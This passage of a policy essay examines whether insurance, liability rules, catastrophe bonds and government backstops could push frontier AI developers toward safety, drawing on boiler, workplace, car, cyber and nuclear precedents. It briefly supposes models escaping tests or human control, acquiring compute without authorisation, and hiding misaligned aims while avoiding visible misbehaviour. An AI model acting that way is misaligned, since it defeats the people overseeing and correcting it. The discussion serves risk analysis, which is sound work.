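The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold boiler insurance that included regular inspections by its own engineers. The engineers had a reason to be thorough, since their employer paid if they missed a crack. Boiler explosions became much rarer, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the fall was due to insurers. Steel was also improving, Massachusetts introduced strict boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and American engineers published a national code in 1915.

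The record of UL (Underwriters Laboratories), the product tester that fire insurers first backed, has a similar problem. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give the example of a device that cuts the power when damaged wiring starts to spark. UL published a standard for the device in 1996, and the American electrical code began requiring the device in 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

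The engineers' figure is a forecast, and the 27% also reflects the effects of every other change in American homes over 23 years. By the 1990s manufacturers were paying for UL's tests, so even a proven benefit would be better evidence for standards and building codes than for insurance.

Workplace injuries offer better comparisons, because American states made employers pay for them at different times. Most did this in the 1910s with workers' compensation laws, which usually required insurance. Trout credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945, although factories were also replacing old machinery in those years. *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (Chelius, 1976) compared states and found that deaths from machinery accidents fell after the change. *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (Fishback, 1987) found that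 deaths in coal mines rose. Miners earned more by working faster and would now be compensated if they were hurt, so they had more reason to take risks, and foremen couldn't easily stop them because they worked out of sight. Neither study separates the effect of insurers' inspections from that of the new liability rule, but the difference between factories and mines suggests that supervision matters a lot.

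Anaesthesia is the case that supporters of insurance cite most hopefully. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers let the American Society of Anesthesiologists study their confidential claims to find out what was killing patients. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices got discounts of 15–25%. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000, according to Trout and colleagues. Hospitals were also buying monitors that warned when a patient was short of oxygen, and claims data had helped make the case for them, so it is hard to separate the insurers' effect from the monitors'. Still, insurers clearly supplied a large record of mistakes from many hospitals, which individual hospitals didn't have.

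### Crash ratings and other evidence from cars

American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999, and attribute much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted. The Institute itself found that drivers of cars with its best rating in a frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst rating. That shows the test measures real differences in safety, but not that it caused manufacturers to build safer cars.

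The timing of some redesigns is stronger evidence. In 2012 the Institute added a test in which a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 models earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then began strengthening that part of their cars, though they had little other reason to do so at the time.

These ratings changed manufacturers' behaviour mainly through car buyers, who want to survive a crash, rather than through premiums. Public ratings of AI models would therefore probably do more to reduce hallucination, which hurts customers, than to stop a model from helping a terrorist.

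Two studies come closer to isolating what insurance itself does to drivers, and they provide good evidence that monitoring makes drivers safer and that insurance cover creates moral hazard. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an insurer that offered possible discounts to drivers who let it track their driving for a few months. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, but those who accepted also became about 30% safer while being tracked. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used differences between states' laws and found that wider insurance cover led to more deaths.

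### Why cyber insurance disappointed

In 2012 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts for them, and update their advice every year, much faster than Congress could pass a law.

The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, conclude that insurers did little to improve security. Most insurers set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security had little reason to expect a lower premium. Insurers checked security with long questionnaires, on which a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication while leaving it switched off on some old accounts. Many attacks went unreported and attackers changed their methods,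 so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

Schwarcz and Wolff draw on the history of the market and insurers' own practices. They don't compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones, so they can't show how many attacks insurance prevented or encouraged. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) also found that some insurers adjusted prices for particular security controls, though many used much simpler formulas. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a commentary published on the OECD's AI policy site, takes the opposite view from Schwarcz and Wolff and calls cyber insurance a central motivator of better security, but it offers no data.

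Insurers have improved since the ransomware surge. They now commonly require multi-factor authentication, and some scan customers' systems from outside year-round. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have blunted the surge by requiring such controls earlier. Competition discouraged this because customers could switch to an insurer that asked for less. American law already let insurers pool claims data, but the large ones did not form a company to do so until 2021.

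### Conditions that separate the cases

Four conditions help explain why insurers seem to have done more for boilers, workplaces and cars than for computer security.

| Insurance | Is the danger stable? | Good loss data? | Do insurers act together, or does one dominate? | Is cover compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Mostly | Yes, from inspections | Yes | Rarely |
| Workplace injuries | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by pooling claims data | Yes, in nearly every state |
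| Cars | Mostly | Yes | Yes, through the Institute | Yes, in nearly every state |
| Cyber | No | Poor | Little until 2021 | No |
| Frontier AI | No | Very poor | Little so far | No |

If a danger is stable, a precaution that worked last year will probably work next year, so the insurer has time to earn back the cost of finding it. Insurers can use loss data to see which precautions deserve a discount. They have more reason to pay for safety research if one insurer dominates the market or if several share the cost, as they do for crash tests. Compulsory cover stops customers from going without insurance to avoid a strict insurer, but they can still choose a lenient one.

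This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and people tend to write histories of the successes. Meeting most of the conditions doesn't guarantee success, as the coal mines show. Frontier AI currently meets none of them well. The industry could change the last three if it wanted better results, but the first depends on the technology.

### Insurers are taking AI out of ordinary policies

Most companies that use AI don't have an insurance policy that mentions it. If a chatbot defames someone, the company may claim on its general liability policy, and the insurer may have to pay for a risk it didn't consider when setting the price. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. Some in the industry think such warnings are overstated. They point out, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent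 risks multiply*, that the company behind the estimate, Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells specialist AI cover.

Insurers have responded by writing exclusions for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced two main forms that insurers can attach to a general liability policy. As AI Central explains in *The coverage gap*, one excludes generative AI from cover for both physical harm and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims. The other excludes it only from cover for advertising injury. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could then lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved.

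The fullest account of this change is *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It cites a report that by April, state regulators had approved over 80% of requests from more than 60 insurers to exclude AI from corporate policies. CSIS calls this regulation "by withdrawal" because insurers are refusing risks when they could be telling customers how to reduce them.

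The main reason is that insurers can't see what customers are doing with AI. They also can't tell what a typical accident will cost. One airline paid 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers, partly to give insurers reliable information.

CSIS's argument that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as one they can't do looks too strong so far, though it may prove true of some cautious industries. Business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, and at least one insurer that asked for an exclusion, AIG, said it had no plans to use it yet. Exclusions can even make a customer more careful, because it has to pay for its own accidents, but they give it no guidance on how to prevent them.

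### The new products and who bears their losses

A small specialist market sells the cover that ordinary policies are dropping. The table gives some examples from CSIS and AI Central.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Armilla | Hallucinations, poor performance and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
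| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performing below an agreed level | One agreed measure for a defined use |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, violations of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
| HSB | Injury, property damage and advertising claims | Small and medium-sized businesses |
| QBE | Fines under the EU AI Act | The customer must show that it follows the Act's governance rules |

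HSB is the old Hartford boiler insurer, now part of Munich Re. QBE's condition is an example of an insurer adding some force to a public rule.

Munich Re's product, which dates from 2018, is probably the easiest to price. The insurer and customer agree on an error rate, someone measures the model's actual rate, and the insurer pays if it is higher. No comparable measurement exists for the chance that a model escapes from a test.

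Managing general agents, including AIUC and Armilla, dominate this market, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A managing general agent designs, prices and sells policies, but separate insurers normally pay most or all of the claims. The agent earns a commission on each sale and sometimes a share of the profit. This arrangement weakens the main argument for relying on insurers to check safety, which is that they lose money when they misjudge a risk. An agent that earned a 20% commission on a $2 million premium and bore none of the losses would keep $400,000 even if the customer later caused a $50 million accident. The insurers behind it could refuse to work with it again, but it might already have sold many such policies.

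### AIUC-1, a standard for underwriting

AIUC launched in July 2025 with plans to combine insurance, audits and its own standard, AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025). The plan resembles the early UL, except that one company both writes the standard and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders include Anthropic's first product hire and the former chief operating officer of METR, which tests frontier models.

AIUC-1 is much more specific than its competitors. It prescribes safeguards against hallucination, such as filters that check whether an answer has support in the source material, and a company must pass outside tests to be certified. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucination, and NIST's framework recommends ways to reduce it without requiring any. AIUC repeats the tests and revises the standard every quarter, while ISO standards typically go years between revisions.

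This makes AIUC-1 more useful to an underwriter but more work to comply with. The comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that three of them work for AIUC. Nobody has yet shown that certified companies have fewer accidents, and the market is so young that there are too few claims to test this.

AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Its controls can cover how a bank should limit what its AI agent may do with customers' money, but not how Anthropic or OpenAI should secure a test environment or when they should delay a release.

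### A map of 55 threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues mapped the market as of 6 May 2026. They listed 55 kinds of threat, largely from catalogues that security specialists use, and 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six exclusions. Three people separately classified each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or lacking a public position. They used language models to help find sources and check consistency. They then discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious label if they couldn't agree.

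| Position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

The researchers based the 52.7% on public statements, mostly marketing, and did not read the contracts that customers sign, so the figure doesn't mean that insurers cover half of AI risk. If a web page said that a product covered hallucination, they counted hallucination as covered, even though the contract might contain conditions that rule out most claims. They say that stricter evidence would give a substantially lower figure.

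The choice of products also affects the results. More than half of the 26 items are AI insurance products, which claim to cover AI, and a new product with ten customers counts as much as a type of policy that millions of businesses hold. The researchers also counted the Insurance Services Office's exclusion as applying to only three threats, because its public wording directly names only those, though a court could read it much more broadly. An earlier table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, shows far less coverage. It compares 14 AI risks with eight main types of corporate insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded.

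The map is more informative about which threats insurers will insure against. Nine products claim to cover copyright infringement and eight claim to cover hallucination, but none claims to cover employees' use of AI tools that their company hasn't approved. No product covers the combined losses if a fault in one widely used model leads thousands of businesses to claim at once. Leung and colleagues consider such losses the one truly new problem for insurance theory, since insurers rely on most of their customers not claiming at the same time.

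A companion paper compared the threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, but the incidents included no case of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may not be newsworthy enough to be reported, so this doesn't prove that insurers cover the wrong things, but it suggests that they prefer losses they can measure and cap.

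### Could cover reach billions by 2030?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC and hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives the most optimistic estimate of how the market could grow. It argues that by 2030 a company using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by combining policies from several insurers. One of its many authors works at GovAI. Others work for insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them have not endorsed every claim in it.

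Reaching $2 billion from today's $50 million would take a fortyfold increase in about four years. Trout and colleagues' estimate is a judgement about what insurers could achieve if they worked together on eight tasks, not the output of a forecasting model. The tasks include sharing incident data, modelling catastrophes, agreeing on contract wording, and testing customers' systems before and after selling cover. I would treat the estimate as a target, because several of these tasks benefit insurers that don't pay for them, and the same report describes how cyber insurers left such work undone for years.

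Trout and colleagues combined public data on AI incidents and AI use from 2023 to 2025. They found that each year incidents roughly doubled while use grew about 4.5 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions. Meanwhile, the worst incidents have become more serious, from invented refund policies to lawsuits over deaths. Insurers can cope with many small claims more easily than with a few enormous ones, so a falling incident rate doesn't necessarily make AI easier to insure.

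Even if the estimate came true, it would mostly concern businesses that build on frontier models. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, because three companies supply over 80% of the market. That exclusion would be hard to enforce. If an AI agent sends money to the wrong account, for example, the insurer needs detailed logs to tell whether the model made a mistake or the customer set it up badly.

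### Whether an insurer has changed a frontier developer's conduct

There seems to be no public case of an insurer making a frontier developer delay a model, add a safeguard or change how it runs tests. The small sums involved help explain why. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. If that cover cost 8% of its limit, in the middle of the range that Trout estimates for catastrophe cover, the premium would be $24 million a year. Even a 25% discount, the most that anaesthetists received, would save OpenAI only $6 million a year, which wouldn't pay for much delay to a major model.

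Developers' contracts also shift many losses to their customers. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A business that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $10 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The business's own insurer might pay the rest, but it has no contract with OpenAI and no right to inspect its models. These terms don't bind third parties such as Hugging Face, which can still sue.

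The incidents of summer 2026 gave insurers a good reason to ask developers for better containment, but the public response CSIS describes was to exclude more from coverage. The Insurance Services Office had confirmed on 10 July, shortly before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Developers' secrecy makes it harder for insurers to offer coverage in return for better containment. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June that restricted access to the most capable models left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

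Insurance contracts are confidential, so an underwriter may have demanded changes that were never made public. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through subsidiaries, which would leave fewer outside insurers able to demand changes.

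## Catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for

The specialist AI policies on sale today pay out tens of millions of dollars at most. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil thinks an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. No company or insurer could pay for that, which is the problem of tail risk. A developer can face fines, damages and higher premiums, but nobody can collect more than the developer and its insurers are able to pay. After the worst catastrophes, the courts that would order payment might not be working.

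### What a trillion-dollar loss does to a penalty

Suppose a developer with $400 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $400 million because a court can't take more than the developer owns. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. On average, it would save society $500 million a year but save the developer only $200 million, so the developer has no financial reason to install it.

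A larger fine wouldn't help, because the disaster would already bankrupt the developer. If the loss were $16 trillion, the safeguard would be worth $8 billion a year to society but still only $200 million to the developer.

Penalties for individuals avoid part of this problem, since an executive may fear prison or personal ruin even if the company is certain to go bankrupt. Ramakrishnan suggests in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that legislatures consider making directors personally liable if their company wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not hired independent investigators. But personal liability also depends on a working court, and the directors could pay only a tiny part of the damage.

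Liability can even make a failing company more reckless. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets causes $50 billion of damage. While the lawsuits continue, it has little left to lose from a second accident, and releasing a risky model that might earn $100 billion could be its only chance of survival. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

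In the 1950s American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they couldn't buy enough insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now runs until 2065. It requires operators to have private insurance, makes them all contribute after a large accident, and caps their total liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current figures.

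| Layer | Who pays | Amount available for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Retrospective charges | All operators, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | All operators, up to 5% more per reactor | About $750 million |
| Further relief | Congress decides whether the government should pay | No fixed amount |

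Operators pay the retrospective charges only after an accident, wherever it happens. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the charge is the same for all large reactors, so a well-run plant pays as much as a badly run one.

The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available and quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, so the retrospective charges weren't needed.

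An accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011 would cost far more than the American system could pay. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, including the clean-up of the plant. That is nearly 12 times the American total. The European system is smaller still. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the private, national and international layers under the Paris Convention provide at least €1.5 billion in total.

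### What made reactors safer

American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to the premium if they find problems. Trout reports that these surcharges match the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and of the industry's own inspectors. The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, though the premiums may have included an extra charge for uncertainty, which would have raised the inferred rate. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

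Accurate insurance prices probably did little by themselves to make operators more careful. A site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year, so even a 50% surcharge would add only about $550,000 a year. The NRC has much stronger tools. It decides whether a reactor may operate, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown.

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practices among them. Membership is voluntary in theory, but an operator that left could lose insurance it needs to stay in business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to have $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites, and the only seller, a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join INPO.

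*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites a case in which INPO's warnings to a utility's board led to the removal of its two top executives. The utility ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the NRC had shut down in 1987 after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO had warned the managers for years, but they lost their jobs only after the government's order. Peer inspection clearly had some power, but it seems to have worked best when a regulator backed it.

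### Strict liability with a cap

In the same paper, Trout proposes a version of the nuclear system for AI. The developer of a frontier model would have to pay for a catastrophe even if it had been careful, and victims couldn't sue anyone else. The law would cap the developer's liability at an amount well above what the developer could pay itself, and would require it to carry insurance. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly make them do less.

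The main objection is that nobody may be willing to sell the insurance. Trout expects the commercial market to fail above $500 million, which is 0.25% of $200 billion. A mutual could offer more, but most of its money would have to come from the developers.

Protecting everyone except the developer from lawsuits would also protect companies that use AI recklessly. If a power company recklessly gave an AI agent control of the electricity grid, the developer would pay for the damage and the power company would owe the victims nothing.

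The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would also impose strict liability for catastrophes. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence standard, partly because it gives a developer that can't pay in full more reason to be careful. He also notes that a model able to find software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. A developer that had to pay for every attack but earned only part of the benefit might withhold a model that did more good than harm. But under a negligence standard, victims get no compensation if the developer was careful.

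### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other frontier developers pay any damages that the responsible developer can't. If a developer with $20 billion caused $100 billion of damage, the others would together owe the remaining $80 billion. A formula based on factors such as training compute and AI revenue would set each developer's share.

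Developers would then have a reason to watch each other and share safety research. Friedman expects them to agree on common safety practices and outside audits, and suggests an exemption from competition law to allow this. To stop a developer from relying on its rivals' money, he would normally make the rivals pay only after the developer had used up its own.

This would greatly increase the amount at stake, but that amount would still be limited. Even if five developers had $400 billion each, which is far more than several of the start-ups have, together they could pay only $2 trillion, an eighth of the cost of COVID-19. A smaller disaster caused by one company's mistake could still bankrupt its careful rivals. Price-Anderson avoids this by limiting the charge per reactor and spreading the cost over 95 reactors.

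AI developers would also find it harder to monitor each other than nuclear utilities did. Most American utilities had local monopolies when they created INPO, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. Friedman's formula, like the nuclear charge, would measure a developer's size better than how careful it is.

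### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a high return each year. If a disaster of a kind specified in advance happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Developers with better safety ratings would pay a lower return.

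The money is in the fund before anything happens, so the developer's bankruptcy wouldn't prevent a payout. The fund could also pay quickly if the contract tied payment to a measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, instead of to a court ruling. But it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.

The proposal's own estimates imply a small market. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which would cover at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss. Investors might also hesitate because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time.

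Investors in catastrophe bonds would still need someone to assess the developers, so Trout and colleagues argue that the bonds can't replace standards, audits and underwriting. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

### A government backstop

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Most insurers had covered terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge, but they quickly began to exclude it. Bank loans often required terrorism insurance, so construction projects stopped and airlines couldn't fly.

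Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring insurers back into the terrorism market. The act requires them to offer cover, and after a large attack the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. Total payouts can't exceed $100 billion a year, though Weil notes that Congress could choose a different limit for AI.

The main objection is moral hazard. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has made people less careful. A similar programme for AI could keep insurance available and help victims, but developers would have less reason to prevent a disaster. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that people could disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

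Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government instead charge developers a risk-based fee for each training run. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer can't pay $600 billion of the damage, so an accurate fee for that part would be $600 million a year. The safeguard would halve the fee, saving $300 million, and cut the developer's own expected losses by $200 million, so it would be well worth its $300 million cost. The government collects the fee before any disaster, so it works even for catastrophes that would destroy the courts or bankrupt the state.

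To estimate the risk, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% of experts said a model had more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the group had predicted that only 25% would, those 40% would earn a reward. A developer's own answer might not count towards its fee, since the developer would want a low fee.

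Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. It can encourage experts to report what they believe, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

### Damages for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punishing developers for disasters that almost happened. Suppose a model escapes, causes $10 million of damage and is caught before it does anything worse. A court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that the developer's carelessness could have caused. If there were 500 such near misses for every $1 trillion disaster, the court would add $1.2 billion in damages for each near miss, for a total equal to the $600 billion of the disaster's damages that the developer couldn't pay.

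American courts might not allow this. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation, and here they would be 120 times as large. Trout also doubts that judges and juries could estimate the risk consistently. The figure of 500 near misses would be little more than a guess, and a developer might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to improve safety.

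More seriously, developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses. The public learned about several of the summer 2026 incidents because developers disclosed them. Ramakrishnan thinks all liability for AI makes developers reluctant to investigate, and having to pay $1.2 billion would make them more reluctant. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm.

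Some catastrophes may also come without a near miss. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his proposal wouldn't work for them.

### Stopping a disaster before it happens

Financial incentives can make a developer more careful, but they can't stop one that decides to take the risk anyway. Stopping that developer requires a check before the model is used or an order to halt. A government might require approval before release or issue an emergency order, an insurer might refuse to cover the model, and a private verifier might refuse to approve it. A standard can specify tests and containment in advance, but someone has to make the developer follow it.

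All of these depend on somebody recognising the danger in time, and insurers have a mixed record of doing so. Trout finds that they usually price a danger reasonably well once they have thought of it. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers that covered business closures had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. But governments failed to foresee the same things, so they aren't necessarily better than insurers at anticipating dangers.

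Governments have secret information about weapons. Trout and colleagues suggest that officials could give insurers summary scores from classified tests, which no private evaluator could produce. For biological weapons in particular, a government test may be the only reliable way to learn that a model is too dangerous.

An order to stop can also come too late, because it can't recall a model that the developer has already published for anyone to download, or a copy that someone has stolen. A check before training or release is more useful in these cases.

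Ramakrishnan now considers such checks more urgent because he thinks dangerous abilities are emerging. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law.

### Whether preventing small accidents also prevents large ones

Insurance can't pay for the worst disasters, but Weil argues that the precautions it encourages against smaller ones also make catastrophes less likely.

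Nuclear power provides some support for this. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made the same mistake, and much of the core melted. The industry might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island if it had acted on the one at Davis-Besse.

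The argument works less well when small accidents and catastrophes have different causes. A model that behaved well until it was capable enough to escape human control might cause no small accidents first. In an online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepted that developers might also learn to prevent the warning signs without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. For example, a developer could train a model to avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that had led to claims without changing its underlying aims.

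If better monitoring costs $30 million a year and prevents $40 million in claims, an insurer has a reason to require it. The monitoring also gives the public some protection from larger disasters at no extra cost. Insurers have little reason to require safeguards that prevent few ordinary claims, such as safeguards against biological weapons, so a government would have to require them.

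## What each framework costs developers and newcomers

A law that required safeguards against biological weapons would cost developers money whether or not anyone attempted an attack. Spending on staff, tests, fees and premiums is the easiest cost to count. Delay can cost more, because a finished model earns nothing while its developer waits for permission to release it. Unclear rules also add costs, since a developer that can't tell what they require may hire more lawyers or keep its product out of a country. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which cited regulatory uncertainty when it declined to release an advanced model in the EU. Meta's explanation isn't proof, because a company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame them, but European customers still went without the model.

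Each framework can keep developers and newcomers from building useful products, usually by raising one of the other costs. The loss of these products is the hardest cost to measure.

| Framework | Main costs | Effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation | Paperwork under disclosure laws; delay if the law requires approval before release | Small if the law exempts them; severe under approval, because they have no older product to live on while they wait |
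| Technical standards | Documents and certification; uncertainty while a standard is late | Heavy, because much of the work is the same for a firm of any size |
| Regulatory market | The verifier's fees and the staff time spent answering it | A verifier needs a minimum fee even from a small customer |
| Liability insurance | Premiums every year | An insurer may charge more, or refuse, if a firm has no record |

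### Estimates for frontier developers

The most detailed cost estimate for frontier models comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules while the EU negotiated the final text of the AI Act. The estimate covers the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version under discussion.

| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Extra internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Share of investment |
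|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁶ | €1.99 billion | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

The total for the larger model is about €1.4 million. The percentages are low partly because the investment includes chips that the developer buys and can reuse for later models. The Future Society also had to guess the price of outside evaluation, because universities and nonprofits such as METR were doing it without charging a market price. It consulted experts and looked at industries such as cars and medical devices. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would surely cost more than one evaluation, because it would monitor a developer all year.

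The estimate also leaves out delay. It assumes that five extra employees would spend more than five months testing the larger model, but counts only their pay. If that testing delayed the release of a model earning $4 billion a year by one month, the developer would miss about $333 million in sales, over 200 times the whole compliance budget. The true loss would be smaller, because some customers would buy later and the previous model would keep earning. Still, a rule's effect on the release date probably matters much more to a frontier developer than the paperwork.

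Most American estimates come from critics of regulation, and they are small next to a frontier developer's budget. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, asked leading chatbots how long it would take to comply with the RAISE Act. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours each year after that. Even at $400 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $1.1 million. These estimates are guesses, because the chatbots had no record of companies complying with the law. They were also based on an earlier bill that required outside audits, a requirement the final law dropped. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a developer can now meet the law's transparency requirement with a system card, a document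 that leading developers already publish with new models.

Official figures aren't much more reliable. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Three business groups objected that the estimate was far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Rinehart also cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

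Insurance could cost far more than any of this. A $2 billion policy, if an insurer would sell one, would cost $160 million a year at 8% of the limit, the middle of Trout's range for catastrophe cover. But much of a premium pays for harm that victims would otherwise have borne. The extra cost to society is the insurer's inspections, administration and profit, plus any useful activity that the premium discourages.

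### What late standards cost

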